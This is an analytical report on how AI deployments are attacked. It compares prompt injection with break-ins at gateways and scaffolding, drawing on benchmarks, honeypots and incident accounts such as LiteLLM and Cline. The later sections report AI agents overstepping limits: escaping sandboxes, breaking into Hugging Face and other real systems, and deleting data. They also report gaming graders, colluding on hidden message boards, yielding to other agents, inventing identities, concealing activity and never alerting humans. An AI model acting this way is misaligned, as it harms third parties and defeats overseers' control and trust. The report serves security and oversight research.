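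| ExploitBench | A known V8 flaw and its patch, with standard defenses on | 222 of 410 runs (54%) |
| OSS-Fuzz | Patched open-source software and a place to start looking, but no clue about any flaw | 17 of about 830 targets (2%) |

In the last of these tests, Mythos 5.1 found at least a crash in 78.7% of its trials but rarely gained control of the program. Claude Opus 5 found crashes just as often but achieved full success on only four targets. The first two tests are closer to the situation of an attacker who starts from a published flaw that the victim hasn't patched, while the last is closer to that of an attacker who wants a zero-day.

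The easier kind of work is quickly becoming routine, as the Firefox results show. Opus 5 succeeded in 52.4% of trials, Mythos 5 in 88.4% and Mythos 5.1 in 98.0%. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview had taken full control through 21 of the 41 flaws, and no other model had done so through more than two, according to Cheng and colleagues. Mythos Preview was also expensive to run, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*.

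SCONE-bench tests attacks on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency, and measures the results in money. Cheng and colleagues put the total value of Mythos Preview's exploits at $35 million, compared with $20 million for the next best model. Few other targets allow such a direct estimate. A smart contract holds the money itself, so the attacker avoids much of the trouble Herley describes in turning access into income.

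None of these tests targeted the kind of scaffolding that surrounds a deployed model. The kernel tasks in ExploitGym come closest, because the agent had to break out of a sandbox, and many agents run in sandboxes that depend on the Linux kernel. ExploitGym is less representative of gateways and tool connectors. It mainly covers errors in how programs handle memory, whereas TrendAI attributed the successful attacks on AI products at Pwn2Own to software that trusted outside input without checking it. Those input-checking flaws may well be easier to exploit, in which case the success rates in these tests would understate an attacker's chances.

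### Why the two sets of rates don't compare

These success rates for manipulation and exploits are accurate, but comparing them doesn't show which works better. Manipulation looks more effective when the 91% for Opus 5 is compared with the 17.5% from ExploitGym, but exploits look more effective when the 98% from Firefox is compared with the 0.1% for Fable 5.1.

The success rates are hard to compare, in large part because the tests define "attempt" differently. In the injection tests, an attempt is one message or document, and the attacker may have 200 of them. In ExploitGym, an attempt is up to two hours of work, and attempts with GPT-5.5 averaged 375 calls to the model. If each call counted as an attempt, GPT-5.5's success rate would be about 0.04%.

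The tests also define success differently. In the Gray Swan contest, breaking one rule in a simulated shop counts, even if the damage would be trivial. ExploitGym requires the agent to run code of its own choosing, which is usually far more useful to an attacker, and an exploit that only reads some of the program's memory doesn't count. The defenses differ as well. Anthropic published injection rates with and without its safeguards, while ExploitGym's headline results come from software with its standard protections turned off.

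Costs are also hard to compare. The Gray Swan contest paid less than $3 in prizes per successful attack, while each of GPT-5.5's exploits cost $259. But the prizes didn't cover the contestants' time, and many of the 62,000 successes must have been repeats of the same trick. The $259 covers the model's work but not that of the people who collected the flaws and built the test environments.

None of these studies attacked the same deployment through both the model's behavior and the scaffolding. Anthropic's system card includes both kinds of test for one model, but Claude is the target in the injection tests and the attacker in the exploit tests, where it attacks browsers and open-source libraries. Claude could have an excellent score on the injection tests even if the gateway in front of it still used a default password.

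A proper comparison would need working copies of realistic deployments, each with an agent, a gateway, tools, credentials and a monitor. Researchers could hide a secret value in each, as ExploitGym does, and count any attacker who retrieved it as successful, whatever the method. Every team would get the same budget, which would have to cover failed development too. Some teams would be allowed to attack only the scaffolding and some only the model. The rest could attack either, and their choices would be the most direct evidence of what attackers prefer. The monitor would have to be able to lock attackers out, because the value of repeated attempts depends on the risk of losing access.

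The study would also need many different deployments. Successes cluster in a few weak scenarios, so 200 attempts on one agent would provide little evidence about the next. Even 40 deployments would leave a wide margin of error. The first version of Shade got past Opus 5 and its probes in 11 of 40 coding scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 43%. The researchers would also have to decide beforehand how to count a team that used an injection to obtain a password and then logged in with it.

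## Attacks recorded on deployed AI systems

Most publicly documented attacks on AI deployments went through the scaffolding. The intruders stole keys, used their victims' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and looked for ways into other systems. Far fewer documented attacks achieved a real compromise by manipulating a model. But investigators are much better at noticing a break-in than a misled model, so the true gap could be much smaller than the recorded one.

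### How researchers observe attacks

A honeypot is a decoy that imitates a real service. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use it, so its owner can treat every visit as suspicious. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes decoys that imitate gateways, agent-building tools and servers running open models. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs a worldwide network of more general decoys called MadPot. Researchers also plant *canary credentials*, fake keys that raise an alarm when someone tries to use them.

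Honeypots mostly attract people who search the whole internet for easy victims. Someone who wants one particular company's contracts has no reason to visit a honeypot. Honeypots also rarely have real work for an agent to do or real colleagues for it to email, so an attacker has little to gain from manipulating the agent.

In an internet scan, researchers contact large numbers of public addresses and count how many run a certain product or accept its factory password. The count measures how many systems an attacker could enter, not how many attackers have entered, and it leaves out all systems on private networks.

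Incident investigators work backwards from the logs and altered files of a system where something has already gone wrong. They learn the most about what an intruder did after getting in, but they often can't be sure how the intruder got in. They also see only the victims who noticed the intrusion.

### Two addresses, 80,469 sessions

GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions between October 2025 and January 2026 on decoys that imitated Ollama servers. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of these sessions (88%) in eleven days. The attackers using them tried at least 73 model endpoints, apparently looking for misconfigured servers that would let a stranger use commercial models at the owner's expense.

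The attackers sent harmless messages. The most common was "hi", and another asked how many states there are in the United States. GreyNoise thinks the senders wanted to find out, without setting off an alarm, which model would answer. So these attackers were writing to models to check whether anyone had left the server open, not to manipulate the models.

Both addresses had previously been used to exploit known flaws in ordinary software, more than 200 between them, and GreyNoise concluded that a professional was building a list of targets. IT Brew (2026) reports that researchers thought such lists could help attackers steal computing power or extract restricted information. This fits well with the work-averse attacker described by Allodi and colleagues, since someone already running a scanning operation can add AI servers to it with little extra work.

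GreyNoise also saw a campaign from 62 addresses in 27 countries that tried to make servers contact outside machines. It judged that the people behind this campaign were probably security researchers or bug hunters, though perhaps not very scrupulous ones. The 91,403 sessions came largely from two campaigns, and this one may not have been criminal.

Zenity Labs recorded tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of addresses between February and June 2026. None contained an exploit, so counting each request as an attack would greatly overstate how often attackers try to break in. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* gives a narrower count of nearly 10,000 attack attempts on AI infrastructure. Some exploited a critical flaw in LiteLLM within five days of its public disclosure.

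### How many gateways are open

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports a scan of 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet. About 295 of them (9.6%) either accepted the default master key or required no login. If the owner hadn't set up a login, the software gave every visitor administrator access. The researchers also found a flaw in one of LiteLLM's login checks and confirmed it was exploitable on hundreds of gateways. LiteLLM has since released patches.

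In the earlier invented example, trying a factory password cost $1 per target. At that price, with nearly one in ten gateways open, a criminal would break even if an open gateway were worth a little over $10 on average. Even a few hours of free access to an expensive model could be worth more than that.

Companies that leave a gateway on the public internet are probably less careful than those that don't, so the share of open gateways among all LiteLLM installations is likely lower than 9.6%. But an attacker who scans the internet sees only public gateways, so 9.6% is the relevant figure for them.

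### Break-ins at gateways and related servers

The three intrusions that Microsoft investigated were into LiteLLM, RAGFlow, which lets a model search a company's documents, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows.

| Product | Likely way in | What the intruder did |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | A flaw in the exposed gateway | Took keys and database records, mined cryptocurrency and left a way back in |
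| RAGFlow | A flaw in the exposed application, not identified | Captured model keys as users entered them |
| Kestra | A flaw that bypassed the login | Looked for secrets in neighboring containers and mined cryptocurrency |

Microsoft has high confidence that all three intruders got in through exposed software. It has low confidence about which flaw gave access to RAGFlow, because several known flaws would have left similar traces.

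The LiteLLM intruder first took credentials, including the connection details for the gateway's database, and used those details to copy the database's records of models and users' keys. The intruder also searched the server for other people's mining programs and removed what they had left behind, evidently expecting that other criminals had already broken in.

The RAGFlow intruder was quieter. Several days passed between the first suspicious activity and the takeover, and Microsoft saw no mining. The intruder's code waited for users to add a model provider and copied the key they typed in. If the copying failed, the code suppressed the error so that RAGFlow would keep working.

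Wiz saw similar behavior on its decoys over 90 days. Attackers installed mining software through a LiteLLM flaw that Microsoft thinks was probably also involved in the case it reported. Some knew LiteLLM well enough to retrieve its master key from the running program, where an ordinary password-stealing tool wouldn't have looked. Others hid a mining program in a folder that looked like it belonged to Claude Code. Wiz adds that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks using the same LiteLLM flaw.

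In June 2026, the security company Darktrace found another case, in which a LiteLLM server had started mining cryptocurrency (Expert Insights, *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware*, 2026). The server connected its owner to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models.

These reports support each other because Microsoft studied real intrusions, Wiz watched decoys and Darktrace was monitoring a customer. But most of them concern one product, LiteLLM. According to Shriki, it is present in roughly a third of cloud environments, which gives attackers a strong reason to learn it well, while a gateway with a few hundred users might not attract any.

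### What thieves do with stolen model access

A stolen model key lets a thief use an expensive service while someone else pays. The thief can use the key directly or rent it out, which avoids much of the difficulty Herley describes in turning access into money. This helps explain why attackers learn how AI software stores its keys, which they wouldn't need to know to mine cryptocurrency, since mining would work on any hijacked computer.

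Some thieves have automated the theft and testing of credentials. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes six rented Google Cloud machines that collected 53 canary credentials for Amazon's cloud from a group of honeypots over six days. Within ten seconds of each theft, the thieves tried the credential on the cheapest model in Bedrock, presumably to check at almost no cost whether it gave access to AI models. The machines all posed as the same web crawler, so a single operation was probably behind all 53 thefts.

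When the security company Permiso let thieves use a stolen key on a honeypot, the thieves ran jailbroken chatbots for sexual roleplay, according to SC Media's *‘LLM hijacking’ of cloud infrastructure uncovered by researchers*. They used the key to run the model at someone else's expense and the jailbreak to make it produce what they wanted.

Zenity found attackers using hijacked AI servers to run hacking agents against other organizations. The server's owner pays for the attack, and the victim's logs may also point to the owner. One company's badly protected gateway can therefore make attacks on other companies cheaper.

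### The tampered LiteLLM release

An attacker who alters gateway software before its users download it can get the keys of thousands of organizations, while one who breaks into a single gateway gets the keys of only one. Attackers altered LiteLLM this way at least twice in 2026.

The group TeamPCP was behind two malicious releases of LiteLLM, versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, according to SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026). The releases stole credentials from the computers that installed them. In August, Ofonagoro reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) that malicious LiteLLM releases may have exposed the credentials of more than 2,500 organizations. The thieves may have used the credentials of far fewer.

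Another tampered release, version 1.107.0, followed on October 21. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) is the company's account of how it happened.

The incident began on May 27, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for running coding agents. The company quickly noticed, removed the file and marked the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.

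On October 10, 136 days later, an intruder used the key to enter the agent system. The agents needed a credential to propose changes to LiteLLM's code, and the company had given them one belonging to the owner of its whole GitHub account. The intruder took this credential and gained full control of every LiteLLM code repository.

The intruder then collected more credentials, including those of two engineers, and searched other internal systems. According to Wang, the intruder was mainly looking for keys to AI models.

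To publish the tampered version, the intruder had to change where the release system got its code. They first tried to get the change approved through the normal process, but failed because few people could approve it. They then used the owner's credential to switch off the restriction, which was more likely to attract attention. A release also normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to speed up releases, so the intruder could start the release as one engineer and approve it as another. Wang points out that the owner's credential would have been enough to remove the rule anyway.

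A tampered version of LiteLLM appeared at 11:40 UTC. Its maintainers noticed shortly before 13:00, blocked the main package by 13:23 and removed the remaining copies by 14:20. Anyone who installed the tampered version in the meantime got malware that steals cloud credentials, developers' secrets and AI provider keys, according to Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026).

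Wang's account doesn't mention any manipulation of a model, even though the intruder's first target was a system for running agents. The intruder had the master key and so didn't need to trick an agent into misusing its credential. The damage was so great because the credential was far more powerful than the agents needed. An attacker might also have been able to steal it with a cleverly worded injection.

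### Cathedral's entry into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, researchers at the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to get into Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. They found this route in under 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026).

From there the researchers reached sales, human resources and IT systems, where they could see meeting notes, pay and job offer details, and messages between staff. Anthropic told reporters that its monitoring had detected some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). The researchers did not get customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

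Anthropic's models had some of the best published results on prompt injection at the time, but this didn't matter because the intruder came in through outside software. The case is weak evidence about what criminals prefer, since Cathedral's researchers wanted to demonstrate a problem and reached the company's office systems, not the scaffolding around a deployed Claude. It is better evidence about how much work an attack takes, since an AI agent did in half a day what might have taken a skilled person much longer. Carlini and colleagues expected this change to make more targets worth attacking.

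### Prompt injection on the public web

Prompt injections are common enough for researchers to collect thousands of them. Most are pranks, self-promotion or attempts by site owners to keep AI systems away from their pages.

Google published a study in April 2026 based on Common Crawl, a public archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for well-known injection phrases, had the Gemini model judge the intent of each match, then checked the results by hand. They needed several steps because most matches were articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

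The real injections Google found included jokes, instructions for summarizing a page, requests to recommend a business over its competitors, and traps meant to waste a crawler's time. A few tried to steal data or delete the reader's files, but these looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Google saw little sign that attackers were using the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

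Google also found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025, but it didn't publish the underlying counts, which may have been small. It gives an economic explanation for the low numbers: injections used to be exotic and difficult, and AI systems often couldn't reliably carry out a malicious instruction even when one got through. Google expects attacks to increase because agents can now do more and attackers can use their own agents to cut costs.

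In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of the same archive and found injections on 9,676 pages, about one in 124,000. With two other sources added, they confirmed 15,387 injections, and 54 templates accounted for 95% of them.

More than half of the injections were meant to make the model produce garbage, such as a string of random numbers. About 4,100 were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, and about 3,100 to expose automated visitors, for example by asking any AI filling in a form to include a telltale word. About 1,500 were meant to improve someone's reputation, including 48 for job candidates. Only 13 were meant to obtain secrets or an AI system's standing instructions. Some injections had more than one purpose.

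In the Common Crawl data, the sites' own operators wrote roughly 81% of the injections, as a defense against visiting AI systems they see as intruders. A headline figure for "prompt injection attacks" on the web would therefore consist largely of site owners' defenses against AI companies' crawlers.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether these injections work by asking 13 models to summarize pages containing 100 different injections, with each page presented in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models followed it 8% of the time when given plain text, while closed models such as GPT followed it in 0.6% of all their runs. In six cases, a model recognized the injection but still followed it.

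These rates are for crude text and a simple task, so they are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do to an agent with access to email. The rates for the two longest formats are also artificially low, because those pages were often too long for the models to process.

Both studies rely on an archive of public pages, which doesn't include private messages, most social media or anything behind a login, where an attacker would try to reach a particular company's agent. A malicious site can also show its injection only to AI agents and give everyone else, including the archive's crawler, a harmless page. Searching for well-known phrases misses unusual wording and other languages. The studies therefore provide good evidence that careless mass injection rarely aims at theft, but hardly any evidence about targeted injection.

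### From an injected title to a published release

The clearest public case of an injection that led to a real compromise involved Cline, a popular AI coding assistant. Security researchers call the underlying weakness Clinejection.

In December 2025, Cline's maintainers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read each new problem report and drafted a first response. They gave Claude far more permissions than the task required, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and Claude, which could run commands, would read it.

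The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this and told Cline privately on January 1, 2026. He got no answer to that message or to three more. He had been testing the attack on a public copy of Cline's code, and someone else apparently found his tests. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs what happened next.

On January 28, an unknown attacker filed a report whose title contained a prompt injection copied from Khan's tests. Claude followed the injection and ran the attacker's code. The attacker then used a weakness in Cline's build system to move from the job that sorted reports to the job that published new versions, and stole the publishing credentials.

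Khan made his findings public on February 9, and Cline removed the vulnerable workflow about half an hour later. But Cline failed to cancel a credential the intruder had already stolen, and on February 17 the intruder used it to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. The injection had only needed to work once, because the stolen credential still worked after the workflow was gone. LiteLLM would also fail to cancel a stolen credential later that year.

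The unauthorized version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. It installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent, and did nothing else unexpected. A researcher quoted by The Hacker News considered the impact low for that reason. Bargury thought Cline was wrong to call the incident low-severity, because the intruder could have sent those users malware.

The attack exploited both the model's behavior and the scaffolding, so analysts could fairly classify it as either kind. Without the excessive permissions and the weak build system, the injected title would have accomplished little. Cline's maintainers could have stopped the attack at several points without making Claude any harder to manipulate.

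Wiz also reports injections against honeypots that imitated tools for building agents. The attackers tried to get an agent to run a command that would contact them, to confirm that the injection had worked. They then sent further commands, and the successful sessions ended with mining software on the machine. These attackers had the same goal as many of those who exploited LiteLLM, but used manipulation where the honeypot offered an agent that could run commands. Wiz inferred the injections from the pattern of activity on the machines and did not record the text behind it, so some of these cases may have had another cause.

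### Are infrastructure attacks really more common?

GreyNoise recorded 80,469 sessions, while Khodayari and colleagues found 13 injections aimed at secrets or standing instructions. These totals are hard to compare because one machine can open thousands of sessions in a day, and one injection can stay on a page for years and reach every agent that visits it. Comparing the number of campaigns would be fairer and would make the difference much smaller.

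Infrastructure attacks also tend to leave better evidence. A gateway that starts a mining program is behaving abnormally, but a manipulated agent uses its usual tools and permissions, and its owner may never look into why it forwarded a particular file. In the Cline case, the intruder closed the report containing the injection within minutes and it was later deleted, but Bargury recovered the text from a public archive of GitHub activity. If the injection had arrived in a company's private email, an outsider could not have recovered it.

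Manipulation could be more common than infrastructure break-ins even if fewer cases are published. Suppose defenders notice and publish half of all break-ins but only one in fifty successful manipulations. Then 20 published break-ins and one published manipulation would imply true totals of about 40 and 50. These rates are invented, and the real ones are unknown. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems* argues that most organizations aren't looking for attacks on their AI systems, and that victims can keep breaches out of public view.

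Only so much manipulation could stay hidden, though. If attackers were regularly getting agents to pay false invoices, companies would notice the missing money and some would trace it to the manipulation. Undetected manipulation is more plausible when the attacker only copies information, because nothing goes missing. The same is true of infrastructure attacks. The RAGFlow intruder who copied keys might have gone unnoticed at a company with less monitoring.

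Most of this evidence also comes from companies that sell security products and choose what to publish. Wiz and Microsoft sell tools for protecting servers and describe those tools alongside their findings. The bias can run in different directions, though. Zenity sells protection for AI agents and has every reason to publicize a dramatic manipulation, but its honeypot reports are mostly about exposed servers. Official lists probably favor infrastructure more consistently. The US government's catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit includes two in LiteLLM, but it can't list an injection that depends only on a model following instructions, because that involves no software flaw.

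The attackers' goals may explain more of the gap than any of these biases. Most of the recorded intruders wanted keys and computing power, which criminals can turn into money in the same way whoever the victim is, so they attacked the gateways and servers that hold both. Stolen computing power wouldn't help someone who wants a procurement agent to approve a bad contract. That attacker needs to get the agent to cooperate, or at least to use its permissions. The record is therefore good evidence that opportunistic criminals currently favor exposed scaffolding, but much weaker evidence about spies, fraudsters who target a particular victim, and others who rarely attack honeypots.

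Very few attackers are known to have tried both routes, but the person who compromised Cline did. That attack exploited a model that followed instructions from strangers. Bargury found that the day before, the same account had tried to exploit an ordinary software flaw in a carelessly written script, on a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for bug hunters. Bargury concluded that the attacker was probably a bug hunter looking for weak automation anywhere, and such a person has no particular reason to care whether the weak part is a script or a model.

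## Incidents and tests in which the model was the attacker

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, later read the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they report that about 1,200 agents had found an unauthorized way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

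### An evaluation with unsolvable tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, the benchmark of 898 real software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to learn how dangerous a model could be and what safeguards it needs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran with reduced safeguards because filters that block hacking would have hidden what the models could do. The evaluation also lacked the standing instructions and automatic reviewers that restrain OpenAI's products, and nobody had switched on the monitors that read a model's reasoning.

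About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on.

OpenAI had put each agent in its own sandbox without internet access. The agents could still install software from a shared package server inside the company, and that server could connect to the internet to fetch packages. The server was one of the few things outside the sandbox that an agent could access.

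Many of the tasks had no known solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898, and Wijk and colleagues report an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the assigned flaw, the only one the instructions allowed. An honest agent could only give up on a task like that, but OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

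There had been warnings in May. During training, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the package server asking whether anyone else had it. Other agents found such notes and started to reply, and by the end of the month some had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed, but the leaders responsible for incident response in early July didn't understand what the messages meant.

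On June 26, agents gained administrator access to the server. Staff traced a security alert the next day to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run didn't need to stop. On July 4, the agents' traffic took the server down. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' messages, and OpenAI restarted the evaluations on July 7.

### The break-in and its discovery

On July 8 the agents found new ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. The agent that started the main message board was asking for help with a task it had decided was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted more than 1,000 messages.

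Over the next two days they took control of an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. They also found 14 credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. By the afternoon of July 11, they had exploited previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and were running their own commands on its servers. OpenAI says they reached 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories and obtained a limited amount of other private data. They went from the first server to administrator access over whole groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

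A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems. On July 19 they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and a security alert about unusual activity finally prompted an investigation. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. When they contacted Hugging Face on July 20, it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion, and the companies realized they might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the following day.

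Most of this was ordinary hacking that used the same kinds of openings human criminals use, such as exposed credentials and unpatched software, although the agents' reasons for attacking were more unusual.

### Breaking in to fool a grader

Within hours of starting the message board, agents worked out how to produce the expected secret value for any ExploitGym task without exploiting anything. Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting these values.

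The agents had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second AI to check that they had used the assigned flaw. They spent days trying to deceive this second AI, but OpenAI had left the check out.

The agents considered replacing the program under attack with an easier one, tampering with the transcripts they expected the model to read, and tampering with the grading process itself. These projects accounted for most of the traffic on the message board from the evening of July 9 until the attack on Hugging Face. The agents altered small parts of some of their own records, but never found a general way past the grader during the period that Wijk and colleagues studied.

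The earlier discussion of scheming models treated misleading a reviewer and breaching the scaffolding as alternatives, but these agents tried to mislead a reviewer by breaching the scaffolding. They wanted a model to reach the wrong verdict, which is manipulation, but they put most of their effort into attacking the software that would decide what the model saw. They had some reason to do this, because many had already seen the expected value and thought the grader would find it in their transcripts. They thought it would then disqualify them whatever they wrote afterwards, since even a persuasive explanation could not remove the evidence from the log.

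OpenAI reports that some models also took a more direct approach and printed text intended to mislead the grader. It lists persuading a grading model as a known form of reward hacking, alongside manipulating the grading software. It doesn't say how often the models tried each, so we can't tell from this incident which approach was more common.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the same effort. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It judged that 97 were interested in the grader or its source code, and 89 in finding a solution or other agents' past attempts. It classified the main motive as getting information about the grader for about 60 agents, and as finding solutions or past attempts for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up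 solutions online. The two accounts overlap, because an agent searching through old ExploitGym runs might have found either information about the grader or solutions.

An agent with an impossible task and days of computing time left had almost nothing to lose. OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the message board. A failed attempt also set the group back much less than it would a lone attacker. Agents that believed they had already spoiled their own chances volunteered for experiments that could end their runs, so that the others could learn from the results. A human gang would struggle to find such volunteers. One agent was reluctant to give up its large remaining budget until others talked it into the experiment.

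### How agents influenced each other

Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but carried on because the task was impossible and their peers were already taking part.

OpenAI describes a case in which an agent decided that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems. Another agent then posted an instruction to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorization and continued, although the second had no more authority than it did. This is very close to prompt injection, so the attack on Hugging Face's software depended partly on models changing other models' behavior, though apparently nobody planned this. Wijk and colleagues mention that it may have happened because OpenAI had trained its models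 to collaborate in some settings.

Pressure from other agents didn't always work. A few agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part. In another case, an agent found that it could send email from the application on Modal and considered politely asking a researcher for access to a private dataset. It asked the message board first, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people), even though the agents were breaking into a company's servers.

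That story concerns a single decision, so it shouldn't be given too much weight. Agents also described malicious changes to Hugging Face's code in innocent-sounding terms, so they were sometimes willing to mislead people. But they almost never thought of asking people for help or warning them. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none of them reported it.

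### Reward hacking or scheming?

The agents were reward hacking. They broke into other systems to try to get a passing score for themselves or their peers. OpenAI found that similar cheating had earned rewards during training and had become more common, which would help explain why agents tried it again.

Parts of the incident resemble scheming. The agents hid their activity from automated checks, kept working together against their instructions, and sought access and credentials that might be useful later. But scheming requires a hidden goal, and nobody has shown that these agents had any goal beyond ExploitGym and helping each other with it. They were also careless in ways that a competent schemer wouldn't be. Their traffic had crashed a server in July, and they discussed their deception openly in reasoning that OpenAI could read.

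Wijk and colleagues looked for attempts to evade human detection and found only rare, weak examples. That is reassuring if the agents' reasoning was a reasonably complete guide to their motives. But in cheating tests by the UK's AISI, described below, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorized action in 40% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.6 Sol had the smaller role in the Hugging Face attack, and nobody has published an equivalent figure for the main model.

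The incident is better evidence of what a schemer could do than of whether one exists. Agents that were supposed to be isolated found each other, divided up the work, and stayed active for days after the first break-in. The earlier argument that copies of a scheming model might cooperate depended on their sharing a hidden goal, but these agents cooperated with only a difficult test in common.

### How far the investigation could go

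The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited their review to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost everything they read dated from July 7 or later. That excluded most of the earlier behavior in training and the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. Their scope also did not include deciding whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

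Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One analysis agent reported a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the analysis agent had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed. The main model in the attack was unavailable, so they couldn't question it or rerun parts of the incident with it.

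OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators say they marked every removal that mattered to their conclusions. METR accepted no payment, but OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 worth of computing used in the analysis. The investigators also admit that their wish for companies to keep inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced some of the wording.

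Given these limits, claims about motives deserve less confidence than the number of messages. That number comes from a copy of the message board itself, which probably held at least 95% of what agents said to each other through the package server. The claims about motives depend on AI classifications of text that was often hard for people to understand.

### Was it an outlier?

Before OpenAI published its findings, AI executives pressed the company to explain how the model rationalized its behavior, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). In late August, OpenAI answered that the incident was an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages that drew other models away from their goals.

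The combination may well have been rare, but OpenAI's own findings suggest that its separate parts were not. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, in both training and testing. Over one training run, OpenAI found that the more serious unauthorized communication and attempts to probe off-limits systems both increased. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had a general tendency to improvise message boards. OpenAI also says it can't easily ensure that every problem in a large training run has a proper solution.

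The number of agents also matters. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of them. If there were 20,000, the 1,200 on the message board were 6% of them, and a smaller share if there were more. Even if an individual agent seldom does something like this, a company could still expect it to happen, because one agent that finds a way out can tell all the others.

A milder problem followed within weeks, when a research model at OpenAI gained limited internet access in September. The company responded by pausing training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already paused some training in August. The September case is some evidence that containment remained difficult even after OpenAI knew what to look for.

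### When the internet was already open

Two sets of incidents at other organizations make the July attack look less isolated, and they also show models choosing different routes.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026 with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had turned off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorized actions against real people or organizations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Only one of the 10 runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which implies that Mythos 5 took such actions in the other nine, about a fifth of its 43 runs.

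In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also planted instructions where it thought other people's AI systems might read and follow them. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

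None of these agents tried to break out of AISI's sandbox or attack its systems, but they had less need to because they already had internet access. Misconfigured instructions had led some to believe that no permitted solution existed, but others acted this way even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic has examined four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. A contractor built the exercises, and the instructions said the models had no internet access, but they did. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the main public site for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

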